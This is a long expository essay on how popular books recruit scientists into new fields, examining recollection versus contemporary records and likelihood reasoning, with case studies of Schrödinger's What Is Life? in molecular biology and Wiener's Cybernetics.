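# Popular Books and Essays as Recruiters of Scientists into New Fields

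## How a text can bring a scientist into a new field, and what would show that it did

Most scientists spend their working lives in or near the discipline that trained them. Occasionally a few leave for a subject that has no departments, degrees or journals of its own, and if they make progress, others follow and the subject becomes a field. Molecular biology began this way in the middle of the twentieth century, when physicists and chemists began studying the gene. Cybernetics, interactive computing, nanotechnology, chaos theory and public research on cryptography also drew their first researchers from other fields, as did AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend.

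People who were in a field at its start often credit a piece of writing with bringing them into it. James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, credited a short book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, credited a magazine article by the engineer Vannevar Bush. These accounts are hard to check, partly because "the book brought me into the field" can mean several things, and partly because the person saying so is usually the only witness.

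A *popular text* is a book, essay, lecture or magazine article that a scientist from another specialty can follow without training in the field. It counts however few people it reaches, so a talk to two hundred physicists is a popular text if a chemist in the room could follow it. A *technical paper* is a paper, report or research agenda (a list of open problems with suggestions for attacking them) for people who already work on the problem or could start to. *Early entrants* join before the field has its own jobs, courses or journals. *Later entrants* join once it has places to work and problems ready for newcomers to take up. A later entrant who credits a book may also have had a supervisor, a lecture course and a job offer, any of which could have been enough. Most of those did not exist for an early entrant, so there are fewer other explanations for the move.

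### Whether popular writing feeds back into science

On one common view, scientists produce knowledge and writers then simplify it for everybody else, with no effect on the science itself. The publisher's description of *Expository Science*, a 1985 volume edited by Terry Shinn and Richard Whitley, gives this as the prevailing view, in which popularisation has nothing to do with the growth of knowledge and mainly concerns the lay public. If that is right, a popular text might still attract later entrants to a field that has results to simplify, but it could hardly attract the founders, who start before there is any finished science to pass on.

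The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner attacked this view in a 1990 essay, whose main passages appear in *Popularization* (2023), a reader's notes on the literature. He described a two-stage model in which popularisation is at best "appropriate simplification" and at worst "pollution", and pointed out that the model suits scientists because it lets them decide which accounts count as distorted. Any later account of a result differs from an earlier one, and whether the difference amounts to distortion is a matter of judgement. Hilgartner also argued that scientists themselves learn about other fields from popular accounts, which shape their beliefs about those fields.

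Cloître and Shinn had reached a similar position in 1985 by comparing texts. In the excerpts that *Popularization* gives, they place scientific writing on a continuum from papers for fellow specialists, through papers for neighbouring specialists and teaching texts, to popular articles. Specialist papers are full of graphs and tightly restricted argument, while popular articles rely on history, industry and metaphor. Popular writing also lets a scientist think aloud about a fragile project, "free from an acute risk of professional embarrassment". Such ideas can be hard to publish in journals. Lewenstein (2007), in *Why should we care about science books?*, gives the example of the geophysicist Harry Hess, who had trouble getting ideas he called "geopoetry" into a regular journal. He published them in a festschrift, a volume in honour of a senior colleague, and the paper became one of the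 founding documents of plate tectonics.

But Cloître and Shinn also thought that metaphor in popular articles often produces what they called "degenerated knowledge": a reader who has only the metaphor cannot work back to the phenomenon it stands for. They found this especially in articles by practising scientists, who they thought were using metaphor to win social approval for science. In *When Scientists Turn to the Public*, Bucchi (1996) argued that the continuum also does not account well for scientists who skip the usual stages and go straight to the public, which Bucchi suspected happens mostly in crises.

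Much of the later argument has been about citizens, and the terms that Bucchi and Trench (2016) review in *Science Communication and Science in Society*, such as deficit, dialogue and engagement, mostly describe dealings between scientific institutions and the lay public. At least one good experiment has studied scientists as readers. *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) begins with a remark from a letter by Charles Darwin, who sometimes thought popular treatises "almost as important for the progress of science as original work". Thompson and Hanley had PhD students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. They posted a random half in January 2015, held back the rest, and compared the wording of journal papers from before and after. Relative to the articles they held back, the posted ones shifted the vocabulary of journal papers towards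 their own by about one meaningful word in 300. The control group was essential because a laboratory breakthrough could prompt both a Wikipedia article and a run of similar papers. A parallel trial in econometrics was uninformative because hardly anyone looked at the pages.

This supports Hilgartner by showing that accessible summaries change what researchers write. But graduate-level chemistry entries are not popular texts in the sense above, and in a later version of the paper Thompson and Hanley concluded that scientists use them much as they use review articles. Influencing one word in 300 is also a much smaller effect than prompting a change of career.

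### The steps into a field

To end up in a new field, a scientist has to learn that the problem exists, judge it worth a career, find a first problem to work on, find people to work with and a job, and then stay. A text can help with some of these steps and not others, so when someone claims that a book "brought" a scientist into a field, we need to ask which steps it helped with.

A popular text has its clearest advantage in making scientists aware that a problem exists, because it reaches people outside the field. Physicists do not generally read genetics journals, and a genetics paper would mean little to a physicist who came across one. To judge whether the problem is worth a career, the reader also needs to know why it matters, whether it is likely to be solved soon, and whether an outsider has any chance of solving it. A journal article rarely has room for these questions, and a referee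 might well cut the answers, but a popular book can spend chapters on them.

The books Lewenstein calls recruitment books seem to have most of their effect at this second step. His main example is Paul de Kruif's *Microbe Hunters*, which senior scientists who became biologists in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s often recall. Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* had a similar effect on graduate students of the 1960s and 1970s, who, according to Lewenstein, found in it the kind of scientist they wanted to be. Most of these readers were choosing a first career, however, and an established scientist gives up much more by changing fields.

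A first research problem is harder to get from a popular text. If Cloître and Shinn are right about metaphor, a reader can finish the book convinced but with no idea what to try. A good research agenda supplies that first problem. Textbooks also help. Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene* (1965) brought together work from crystallography, biochemistry and genetics, and universities set up courses around it, so later entrants could take the training that the founders had to assemble for themselves.

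A text helps a reader find people and jobs in a new field mainly by giving them a name to write to. Whether they then stay depends more on results and money than on anything in print. But who stays affects the evidence, because a chemist who read the book, joined, got nowhere and went back to spectroscopy does not write a memoir about the founding of the field.

### Recollections and records

Most claims about founding texts rest on *recollection*, a scientist's own account, years later, of what drew them in. The historian Frederic Holmes, in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, reports that some historians treat such accounts with "radical mistrust" because they consider memory unreliable and think the scientist has a vested interest. The psychologists Bernstein, Nourkova and Loftus (2008), in *From Individual Memories to Oral History*, argue more generally that memory is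 very open to error, and that an individual's errors can pass into a group's shared past.

Research on childhood maltreatment shows how much people's later reports can differ from records made at the time. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies with 25,471 people, found that more than half of the people with maltreatment on record did not report it later, and more than half of those who did report it had no matching record. People have reasons to hide or forget maltreatment that do not apply to a favourite book, so these figures do not carry over to scientists' accounts of their reading. Both kinds of error probably still occur, since a scientist may forget a book that mattered or sincerely credit one that did not.

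Scientists' recollections of what drew them to a field are less reliable when the field has succeeded. People in an established field like to trace it to a founding text, and anniversary lectures and textbook introductions supply one. A student who repeatedly hears that the field began with a certain book can easily come to remember, decades later, being thrilled on first reading it. Nobody collects the recollections of people who read a stirring book about a field that never formed, because there are no founders to interview. A list of founding texts therefore makes popular writing look more powerful than it is.

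A *contemporary record* is a letter, notebook, citation or application from around the time of the move. It is dated, and its writer did not yet know how the move would turn out. But applicants write to please a committee, and authors cite with their referees in mind. Citations are an especially poor record of popular reading. Thompson and Hanley report an earlier count in which only 0.01% of scientific articles cited Wikipedia directly. They give two reasons, which would also apply to popular books: experts may not like to admit to using such a source, and universities do not require a citation for common knowledge. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a book had no influence. A letter that discusses the book and predates the move at least shows that the scientist had already read it.

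### The readers who stayed where they were

Even if all their recollections are accurate, founders cannot know how many comparable scientists read the same book and did nothing about it.

Take some invented numbers. A field has 20 founders, and 16 of them, or 80%, had read a certain book before they joined. Now suppose that 70% of comparable scientists who stayed away had read it too, where "comparable" means something like the same age, training and kind of post. The likelihood ratio compares how common the reading was in the two groups:

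P(read the book | joined) / P(read the book | stayed away) = 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.1

Learning that a scientist had read the book should multiply the odds that he or she was a founder by about 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's opinion. If only 20% of those who stayed away had read the book, the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the same 16 founders would be much stronger evidence. The two cases differ only in how many of the scientists who stayed away had read the book, and nobody interviews those scientists.

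Twenty founders is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%, so with the 70% figure the true ratio could easily be below 1. The figure itself, whether 70% or 20%, is also very hard to find out. Sales are a bad guide to it. Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* sold 700,000 hardcover copies in its first year, but Lewenstein describes it as the book that "everybody bought but nobody read".

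Even a solid ratio of 4 does not prove that the book caused anything. People already interested in a question are more likely both to read a book about it and to go and work on it. In an invented case where the book has no effect, 120 of 720 comparable scientists were keen on the question before the book came out. Four in five of the keen scientists read it, as did one in ten of the others.

| Scientists | Number | Joined the field |
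|---|---|---|
| Already keen, read the book | 96 | 16 |
| Already keen, did not read it | 24 | 4 |
| Not keen, read the book | 60 | 0 |
| Not keen, did not read it | 540 | 0 |

Among the keen scientists, one in six joined whether or not they had read the book, so it made no difference to anybody. Yet 16 of the 20 founders (80%) had read it, against 140 of the 700 scientists who stayed away (20%), so the likelihood ratio is again 4. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if every physicist of a generation had read some book, the ratio would be exactly 1 even if none of the founders would have moved without it.

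### What would have happened anyway

Whether a text brought a scientist into a field depends on the *counterfactual*, what the same person would have done without the text. Perhaps they would never have heard of the problem, or perhaps a colleague would have mentioned it two years later. The scientist's recollection will sound the same in both cases, and no one can observe what would have happened without the text.

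Occasionally an accident does something close to that. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1991) announced a study in which the sociologist David Phillips looked at papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that *The New York Times* had covered in 1979. In their first year they received 73% more citations than other papers of the same category in the same issues, and they stayed ahead in each of the ten years Phillips followed. The journalists may just have picked better papers, but a strike in 1978 let Phillips test that explanation. For three months the newspaper printed a reduced edition of record without selling it to the public, so its staff still chose papers to cover but readers never saw the coverage. From the citations to papers from those months, Phillips concluded that good selection could not explain the advantage and that the coverage itself had drawn researchers'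 attention.

Citing a paper takes much less commitment than changing fields, and no strike interrupted the distribution of any of the founding texts to provide a comparison. The nearest substitute is a dated record of what the person was doing before reading the book. If a physicist's notebooks are full of genetics two years before the book came out, the physicist was probably already moving into the field. If they contain no genetics, and the subject changes within months of a dated reading, with no new job or supervisor to account for it, the case that the book prompted the move is much stronger.

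## Schrödinger's What Is Life? and molecular biology

Molecular biology explains heredity and other workings of the cell by the structure of large molecules, mainly DNA and proteins. Many who built the field in the 1940s and 1950s had trained as physicists. A surprising number of them, and several biologists, later credited a short book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, *What Is Life?* (1944), with drawing them to the field. Most historians who have examined that testimony since the 1980s have doubted it.

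### From the lecture hall to the book

Schrödinger shared the 1933 Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in creating quantum mechanics. He gave up his chair in Berlin that year in protest against the Nazis, and after several moves he reached Dublin, where the Irish premier Éamon de Valera had founded an Institute for Advanced Studies. The institute's statutes required it to hold public lectures every year, and for 1943 Schrödinger chose to talk about physics and biology.

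Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, reconstructs the lectures from letters and archives. Schrödinger spoke at Trinity College on three Fridays in February, and so many people came that he had to repeat each lecture the following Monday. The audience of about 400 included de Valera, cabinet ministers and diplomats. Schrödinger's wife wrote to the physicist Max Born that people arrived an hour early with newspapers and sweets, as if for an opera premiere.

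Schrödinger warned his listeners that the subject was difficult and that the lectures "could not be termed popular". But he left out nearly all the mathematics and wanted both physicists and biologists to follow him. The printed version had 91 small pages, five references to the technical literature and fewer than ten equations.

The Dublin publisher of *What Is Life?* cancelled the book after the proofs were made up because Schrödinger refused to cut an epilogue that drew on Hindu philosophy. His friend, the chemist Frederick Donnan, then placed it with Cambridge University Press, which published it in December 1944. Within three years Cambridge had arranged translations into six languages, and by 1948 scientific journals and the popular press had printed at least 65 reviews. According to *Perspectives*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, the book has sold more than 100,000 copies.

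### The argument

Schrödinger began with what a physicist would expect of a living thing. Heat keeps atoms in constant disorderly motion, so nobody can predict what a single atom will do. The laws of physics and chemistry are dependable only because they describe enormous numbers of atoms at once. For example, fog in a closed vessel sinks at a steady speed, while each droplet jitters at random.

He then put a number on how dependable such laws are. If a certain volume of gas should contain n molecules, a count at any given moment will typically be off by about √n. The relative error is therefore

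√n / n = 1/√n

If a law predicts 100 molecules in a given volume, the actual number will typically differ by about 10, or 10%. If it predicts a million, the difference will be about 1,000, or 0.1%, which Schrödinger still thought "not overwhelmingly good" for a law of nature. An organism that depends on laws of this kind must therefore contain a vast number of atoms, as both whole bodies and single cells do.

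Genes do not fit the 1/√n rule. By the 1940s geneticists had evidence that a gene contains not much more than a million atoms. Schrödinger took the whole development of the organism to depend on the genes, and by this rule a million atoms is too few for such reliable behaviour. Yet genes last for centuries. His example was the Habsburg lip, the jutting lower jaw that appears in portraits of the Austrian ruling family over several hundred years. Throughout that time the gene responsible was at body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero, with heat shaking every atom in it.

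The way out is that the rule applies to particles that move independently, like the molecules of a gas, and the atoms in a gene do not. In the late 1920s the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London had used quantum mechanics to explain the chemical bond. Schrödinger argued that bonds of this kind make the gene a single large molecule, as solid as a crystal. It keeps its arrangement until heat happens to deliver enough energy, all at once, to push it over a threshold into another stable arrangement of the same atoms. That jump is a mutation. The standard formula for the average wait is

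t = τ e^(W/kT)

where W is the height of the threshold, kT is the typical heat energy of a particle at temperature T, and τ is roughly the time of one atomic vibration, say 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. If W is 30 times kT, the wait is about a tenth of a second. If W is 60 times kT, it is about 36,000 years. So one picture accounts both for the great stability of genes and for the sudden, rare changes in them.

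An ordinary crystal repeats one pattern throughout, like wallpaper, so it can carry very little information. Schrödinger therefore proposed that the gene is an "aperiodic crystal", equally solid but without the repetition, and compared it to a Raphael tapestry. The order of its parts could spell out what he called a code-script. He used Morse code to show that such a script needs few kinds of part, since two signs in groups of up to four give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 combinations, more than enough for the alphabet.

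Later writers often call Schrödinger's "code-script" a forecast of the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate DNA sequences into protein sequences. Nicholson argues that Schrödinger meant something much broader, a full set of instructions for building the organism together with the power to carry them out. Schrödinger also guessed that the hereditary molecule was a protein, although Oswald Avery and two colleagues published experiments identifying it as DNA in the same year as the book. His vocabulary caught on, and biologists were soon talking of codes and information, even though attempts to apply the mathematics of information theory to organisms failed.

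Schrödinger also concluded that if a tiny solid structure governed the organism, living matter obeyed the known laws of physics but probably also involved "other laws of physics" that were still undiscovered. He called this conclusion "my only motive for writing this book".

### What the founders remembered

Maurice Wilkins, whose X-ray work helped to establish the structure of DNA, was the first to credit the book in public, in his Nobel lecture in December 1962. He had worked on the atomic bomb, had lost some interest in physics partly because of it, and was looking for a new field as the war ended. Schrödinger's book, he said, "encouraged me to move into biology". Francis Crick, who had designed magnetic mines during the war, wrote in 1965 that the book had been "peculiarly influential" among people who joined the field just after the war, because it gave them the idea that molecular explanations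 of life were "just around the corner". Seymour Benzer, a physicist who went on to map the inside of a gene, told the historian Horace Freeland Judson, in a remark published in 1979, that he had always had a "latent interest in biology" but that Schrödinger's book "turned me on" in about 1946.

James Watson told his story most often, so his accounts are the easiest to compare with one another. In 1966 he wrote that from the moment he read *What Is Life?* he was "polarized toward finding out the secret of the gene". Watson (1993), *Succeeding in Science*, gives much more detail. He was 17 and had just come back to the University of Chicago from a summer in the North Woods when he "spotted the tiny book". Without it, he wrote, "I would have spent my life studying birds". Twenty years later he told the biologist Jerry Coyne that he had read the book because a local newspaper reviewed it. Coyne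 reported the conversation in *The great man*, on his website Why Evolution Is True (2013).

In all three versions, Watson read Schrödinger at Chicago and turned to the gene, but the details are less reliable. Coyne names the newspaper as the *Chicago Sun-Times*, but no paper had that title until 1948, after Watson had left the city, so it was presumably the older *Chicago Sun*. Nicholson dates the reading to 1946, but Watson entered the university in 1943 at 15, which would make him 17 in the autumn of 1945. Such slips are normal after fifty years and do not make the story false.

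The claim that Watson would otherwise have studied birds for life is harder to accept. He had no way of knowing it, and it first appears in a talk for the fortieth anniversary of the double helix, where it illustrated the advice that success in science takes luck. The Simons Foundation's *James D. Watson* (2013) mentions a second influence, a course by the geneticist Sewall Wright that strengthened his new interest. Watson was also an undergraduate choosing a first career, so he gave up little by changing his mind.

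Crick had more to give up, and his fuller account gives the book a smaller role. In a passage from Judson's interviews that a reader posted beneath Coyne's article, Crick says he never doubted his motives. He was an atheist who wanted to work against vitalism, the belief that life depends on something beyond physics and chemistry. After deciding to leave the Admiralty at about thirty, he spent some weeks choosing between two subjects relevant to vitalism, the borderline between the living and the non-living, and the brain. He chose the first because his physics seemed more relevant there. Schrödinger gave him the impression that "exciting things in this field were not far off". On this account, Crick already had his purpose, and the book raised his estimate of how soon the work might produce results, which can easily settle a choice between two careers.

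Judson concluded from his interviews that "everybody read Schrödinger". This is weaker evidence of recruitment into biology than it sounds, because nobody seems to have counted the readers who stayed in physics. The sales figure covers several decades, so it gives little idea of how many physicists had read the book by, say, 1947.

### Doubts about the witnesses and about the science

Pnina Abir-Am, a historian of science, challenged this testimony in 1985. She read the tributes as a new discipline's attempt to gain legitimacy by claiming a distinguished ancestor. She argued that Schrödinger suited the role because he had helped to overturn physics and was still thoroughly respectable, which was how molecular biologists wanted other scientists to see them. He also reasoned from physical principles without much concern for chemical detail, as they hoped to do. He had taken no further interest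 in the subject, but he died in 1961 and so could not dispute the role.

Lily Kay later wrote of a "founding father" narrative, and Leah Ceccarelli of an "ex post facto bandwagon" that scientists joined to justify their own career choices. Evelyn Fox Keller thought that Schrödinger's standing in the field owed much more to the politics of the discipline than to the usefulness of his arguments about biology. The timing of the tributes supports their case. Wilkins, Crick, Watson and the rest published theirs in the 1960s or later, when the field had its Nobel Prizes and scientists had more reason to shape its history.

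This explains well why the founders kept mentioning the book in public, but it is a much weaker argument that the book had not affected them, because people with a motive for telling a story often tell a true one. To make a stronger case, the sceptics would need letters or notebooks from the 1940s showing that a founder was already moving into biology before he read Schrödinger. The dates alone are enough to establish this for Max Delbrück and Max Perutz, who changed fields in the 1930s, but neither of them claimed that the book had converted him.

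The chemists objected to the science. In 1987, the centenary of Schrödinger's birth, two Nobel laureates reassessed the book and criticised it harshly. One of them, Linus Pauling, had been disappointed when he first read it and still thought that Schrödinger had made no contribution to the understanding of life. He particularly disliked the chapter on entropy, a measure of disorder, in which Schrödinger said that organisms stay alive by feeding on "negative entropy". Pauling thought this a muddled substitute for free energy, the quantity that chemists use. Schrödinger had already conceded part of this point. In the book he made fun of restaurants that print the energy content of dishes on the menu, but in a note to a later edition he accepted a colleague's correction that the energy does matter and withdrew the joke.

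Perutz, who had worked out the structure of haemoglobin, wrote of Schrödinger that "what was true in his book was not original" and that biologists already knew most of the original part to be wrong. Schrödinger's genetics was out of date because he had missed the 1941 finding that each gene controls one enzyme. A chemist would not have seen a paradox in the stability of the gene, since chemists know that bonds hold molecules together.

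Perutz was one of the book's harshest critics, yet he took for granted that it had recruited people. The summary of Perutz (1987), *Physics and the riddle of life*, opens by stating that the book "drew several of the brightest physicists into molecular biology". His memory is open to the same doubts as everyone else's, but he did not need to claim Schrödinger as an intellectual ancestor, so the motive that Abir-Am describes does not explain his account.

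### What survives from the 1940s and 1950s

Nicholson accepts that molecular biologists used Schrödinger's name strategically in the 1960s, but he rejects the further suggestion that they had paid little attention to *What Is Life?* until then. The record supports him. Besides the early reviews, there was a 1946 conference in Washington, "The Physics of Living Matter", organised by the physicist George Gamow. According to Schrödinger's biographer Walter Moore, Delbrück opened it by saying that the book was the stimulus that had brought them all together. In a popular book of 1953, Gamow included a thinly disguised Schrödinger and joked about a *maladia biologica* that was spreading among physicists and making them breed bacteria. Readers would have to know of such physicists already to get the joke, so it is fair evidence that people were connecting the book with physicists' migration into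 biology before molecular biology had much prestige to defend.

The most personal document is the letter Crick sent Schrödinger on 12 August 1953, four months after *Nature* published the structure of DNA. Enclosing reprints, Crick wrote that he and Watson had discovered in conversation that "we had both been influenced by your little book", and that "aperiodic crystal" looked like being a very apt term. *Schrödinger's "What is Life?" at 75* (Phillips, 2021) reproduces the page. The letter was private and written nine years before Wilkins's lecture, so it cannot have been part of a public campaign for legitimacy. But Crick was recalling influences from some years earlier, when both men had changed direction. They had also just had a great success, and he was likely to be generous in a polite note to a famous man. Schrödinger does not seem to have answered.

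Nicholson argues more ambitiously that Schrödinger's ideas shaped how molecular biologists thought as well as whom they admired. Schrödinger held that order in an organism comes from the order already present in a single rigid molecule, whereas earlier biochemists had attributed it to the average behaviour of large numbers of molecules. Nicholson finds the same outlook in the later view of proteins as tiny machines and the genome as a program.

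His best evidence is Laurent Loison's 2015 study of Jacques Monod, a French biologist who won a Nobel Prize for work on how cells switch genes on and off. Monod at first explained phenomena such as the growth of bacterial cultures statistically, but by the late 1950s he had adopted the mechanical view. In unpublished lecture notes from that time, he named Schrödinger while contrasting the two views, and wrote that the ribosome, the part of the cell that assembles proteins, seemed to work "like a clock or a precision machine tool". Monod didn't write these notes for posterity, so they are better evidence than a memoir. But he was already a biologist, so they show that the book changed how he thought about cells, not that it drew him into biology.

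The broader thesis is also harder to establish than the Monod case. Nicholson grants that one of the field's central ideas, that molecules recognise each other by fitting shapes, developed independently of Schrödinger, largely through Pauling. Some of the likeness between Schrödinger's cell and the textbook cell of 1970 must therefore be coincidence. Nicholson also thinks the picture was wrong in important respects, because proteins are soft and changeable and much of the gene's stability depends on other molecules that constantly repair it.

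### One idea in a paper and in a book

Schrödinger took his model of the gene from "On the Nature of Gene Mutation and Gene Structure", a 1935 technical paper by the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer and the theoretical physicist Max Delbrück. Timoféeff-Ressovsky reviewed the research on mutation, and Delbrück proposed that a gene is a molecule and a mutation a jump between stable arrangements of its atoms. *What Is Life?* has a chapter on "Delbrück's model", and the embryologist Conrad Waddington even called the book a rewriting of the paper.

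The paper came out in German in a journal that folded after three issues, and Delbrück later said that it had been given "a funeral first class". Perutz thought that without Schrödinger it would have stayed unknown outside genetics and radiation biology. That is probably a little too strong, because another physicist, Paul Ewald, already knew of the paper and drew Schrödinger's attention to it in 1942. Still, the book was easier to come across, since an undergraduate in Chicago could read about it in a newspaper.

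Appealing to physicists was not new either. In 1936 Hermann Muller, one of the century's leading geneticists, told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that geneticists could not analyse the gene further by themselves and that physicists must step in. "Who will volunteer to do so?" he asked. Muller knew far more genetics than Schrödinger, who had studied one of his papers closely in the early 1930s but did not cite him in the book. No founder in Nicholson's collection of tributes mentions Muller's appeal.

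Wilkins said that the book influenced him because Schrödinger wrote as a physicist, and that a well-informed account of large molecules by a chemist would probably not have had the same effect. He thought the idea of an aperiodic crystal was further from the truth than the chemist's idea of a large molecule, but it appealed to physicists. Benzer was struck by the likeness between the gene and the crystals he was already studying. Perutz objected that a chemist would have found no puzzle. He was right, but the puzzle was real for readers who had learned physics from the behaviour of gases, and Schrödinger was telling them that the solution lay in quantum mechanics.

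Gunther Stent, who had joined the field himself, gives more weight to romance in *Waiting for the Paradox* (1966). He believed that the hope of finding "other laws of physics" was what really fascinated the physicists. If he was right, they came partly because of a misunderstanding. Nicholson argues that Schrödinger expected merely new mechanical principles, like those an engineer familiar only with steam engines would have to learn to understand an electric dynamo. The hope of a paradox that ordinary physics could not explain came from Delbrück, who got it from Niels Bohr. By 1961 the physicists had more or less worked out the mechanism of heredity in simple viruses without finding any new laws.

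Schrödinger gave up some accuracy for clarity. The 1935 paper ends by rejecting the idea that genes are the starting points of development and assigns that role to the cell as a whole, whereas Schrödinger put genes in control of everything. Nicholson traces Schrödinger's view to a dispute among physicists. Bohr and Pascual Jordan had suggested that quantum uncertainty might help to explain life and free will. Schrödinger thought this was nonsense and answered with a rigid gene that ruled the cell like clockwork. When Ewald offered him more biology to read, he snapped that he could not read the entire literature. He was not trying to found a field, and in 1950 he told a visitor that the book had been "a purely personal venture".

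### Other things that drew physicists to the gene

The book arrived when many physicists were looking for something else to do. Stent described a "general professional malaise" among them after the war, and Wilkins connected his own with the bomb. Blue Skies Bench Space, a website on the history of biology, quotes the French molecular biologist François Jacob on the disgust that many young physicists felt, and attributes much of the book's success to its timing. Some of them would surely have left physics even if Schrödinger had never lectured. Biology was an obvious choice because parts of it were already hiring. In 1946 the physicist John Randall was setting up a biophysics laboratory at King's College London, wanted physicists to staff it, and recruited Wilkins. A disillusioned physicist with an offer like that could have moved into biology without the book's influence.

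Money was also available. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation from 1932 to 1954, coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938 and funded much of the research that created the field. Large government grants came after the double helix, so they can explain the rush of later entrants but not the founders' entry.

The book's strongest rival as a recruiter is the "phage group", scientists who studied bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage can produce about a hundred copies of itself in half an hour, which makes phages convenient for studying reproduction. Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey had each begun working on them by the late 1930s, and Stent dates the group's origin to their meeting in 1940. It gained only a few recruits in its first five years. In 1945 Delbrück started an annual summer course at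 Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, to win over physicists and chemists, a purpose Stent called "frankly missionary". When the group held its first international symposium near Paris in 1952, it had about fifty committed members.

This growth is hard to credit to any one cause, because the war ended, the course began and *What Is Life?* reached American readers in the same year. Stent thought the book helped the course along, which is plausible, but the timing would be the same if the course had caused nearly all of the growth.

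Delbrück's next project offers a rough comparison. Around 1950 he began to lose interest in phages and turned to the senses, choosing to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. Nearly all his recruits were again physicists. About ten years after the group formed, it was still small, and Delbrück had only recently started a summer course for it. So his reputation and an open problem were not enough to produce rapid growth. The comparison does not show whether the group grew slowly because it lacked a course, a famous book or a problem as tractable as the gene.

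Delbrück, who organised the recruiting, had himself come to biology in the 1930s because of Bohr's ideas about life and physics, which Bohr put forward largely in public lectures. He was thus, in a way, a recruit of popular science too, though of Bohr's rather than Schrödinger's.

The Cold Spring Harbor course taught experimental methods, which the book did not. Stent pointed out that Schrödinger "offers no concrete suggestions" about how to study the gene, only a prediction that progress would come from biochemistry, physiology and genetics. A physicist who finished the book in 1946 might be eager to find out what genes are made of but have no experiment to do. At the course, he could learn to handle phages in a few weeks and find colleagues.

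After graduating in 1947, Watson went to Indiana University, where Luria gave him a doctoral project on phages, and he spent the summer of 1948 at Cold Spring Harbor. He knew from Avery's experiments that genes were probably made of DNA. He then moved to Copenhagen, and while based there he attended a small conference in Naples. There he happened to hear a talk by Wilkins and saw an X-ray photograph suggesting that DNA had a regular structure that could be worked out.

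## Wiener's Cybernetics

In 1948, four years after *What Is Life?*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics: or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, which also encouraged scientists to cross between the physical sciences and biology. The book gave a new science its name and sold far better than anyone expected. But the people who created cybernetics were already working on it when the book came out, and the subject never became a discipline with its own departments.

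### Feedback in a thermostat and in an arm

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, traced the central idea to his war work. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at where a plane will be when the shell arrives. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to design a machine to predict that position. The machine turned out not to be worth building. But the pilot and the gunner were both parts of the system, so Wiener and Bigelow had to think about how people control their own movements. They concluded that people do so largely through *feedback*, in which a system measures the gap between what it is doing and what it is meant to do, and uses that gap to correct itself.

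When a room is colder than the setting on its thermostat, the thermostat turns on the heating, the room warms up, and the higher temperature makes the thermostat turn the heating off. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes this kind of negative feedback as a circular causal loop, because the effect of each action helps to determine the next one.

The benefit is easiest to calculate for a thermostat that adjusts the heat gradually instead of switching it on and off. Take an invented house that cools by 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree of difference between the room temperature T and the air outside. The thermostat is set to 20°C, and it warms the room by 2.4 degrees an hour for every degree that T is below 20. The room settles at the temperature where the warming equals the loss:

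2.4 × (20 − T) = 0.1 × (T − outside temperature)

With a thermostat, the room settles at 19.2°C when it is 0°C outside and at 18.8°C when it is −10°C outside. A heater fixed at the output that gave 19.2°C on the milder day would let the room fall to 9.2°C on the colder one. The thermostat needs no outdoor thermometer because it responds to the cold's effect on the room. Wiener's own example was a ship's steering engine, which uses feedback to bring the rudder to the right angle however hard the sea pushes against it.

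Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose the same thermostat takes a reading only once an hour and leaves the heat unchanged in between. If the room starts 0.2 degrees above its settled temperature, it will be 0.28 degrees below after one hour, 0.38 above after two and 0.52 below after three. Each correction is too strong and comes too late, so the swings, which engineers call hunting, grow until the heater reaches its limits.

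Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if people control their arms by feedback, some illness ought to produce the same fault. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshot when they tried to pick up something like a pencil, and then swung uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that there were such patients. Doctors called the condition purpose tremor and often found it in people with an injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Wiener considered this a striking confirmation. It was a good guess, but the tremor does not prove that the nervous system corrects itself the way a steering engine does.

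A thermostat depends on temperature readings, and an arm depends on signals from the nerves in its muscles and joints. Because both rely on messages, Wiener treated control and communication as one subject. His unit of information was a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, now called a bit. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such decisions, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a message that does this carries three bits whether it travels along a wire or a nerve. Wiener also treated information as the opposite of entropy, and cited Schrödinger, who had written of "negative entropy".

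### A bestseller full of mathematics

*Cybernetics* had sold over 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to Stephan's review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). Kline attributes some of these sales to what he calls the "Hawking effect", after the famously unread *A Brief History of Time*. Wiener's readers had good reason to give up. Mathematical notation appears without warning at around page 60, according to American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago*, and Wiener admitted that the first edition was full of misprints.

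History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing* reports at least five American printings in 1948. It says the book's popularity was helped by reviews in magazines such as *Time*, which told readers that calculating machines could go insane. Kline also thinks the word "cybernetics" caught on because it gave a name to people's worries about automation and "electronic brains".

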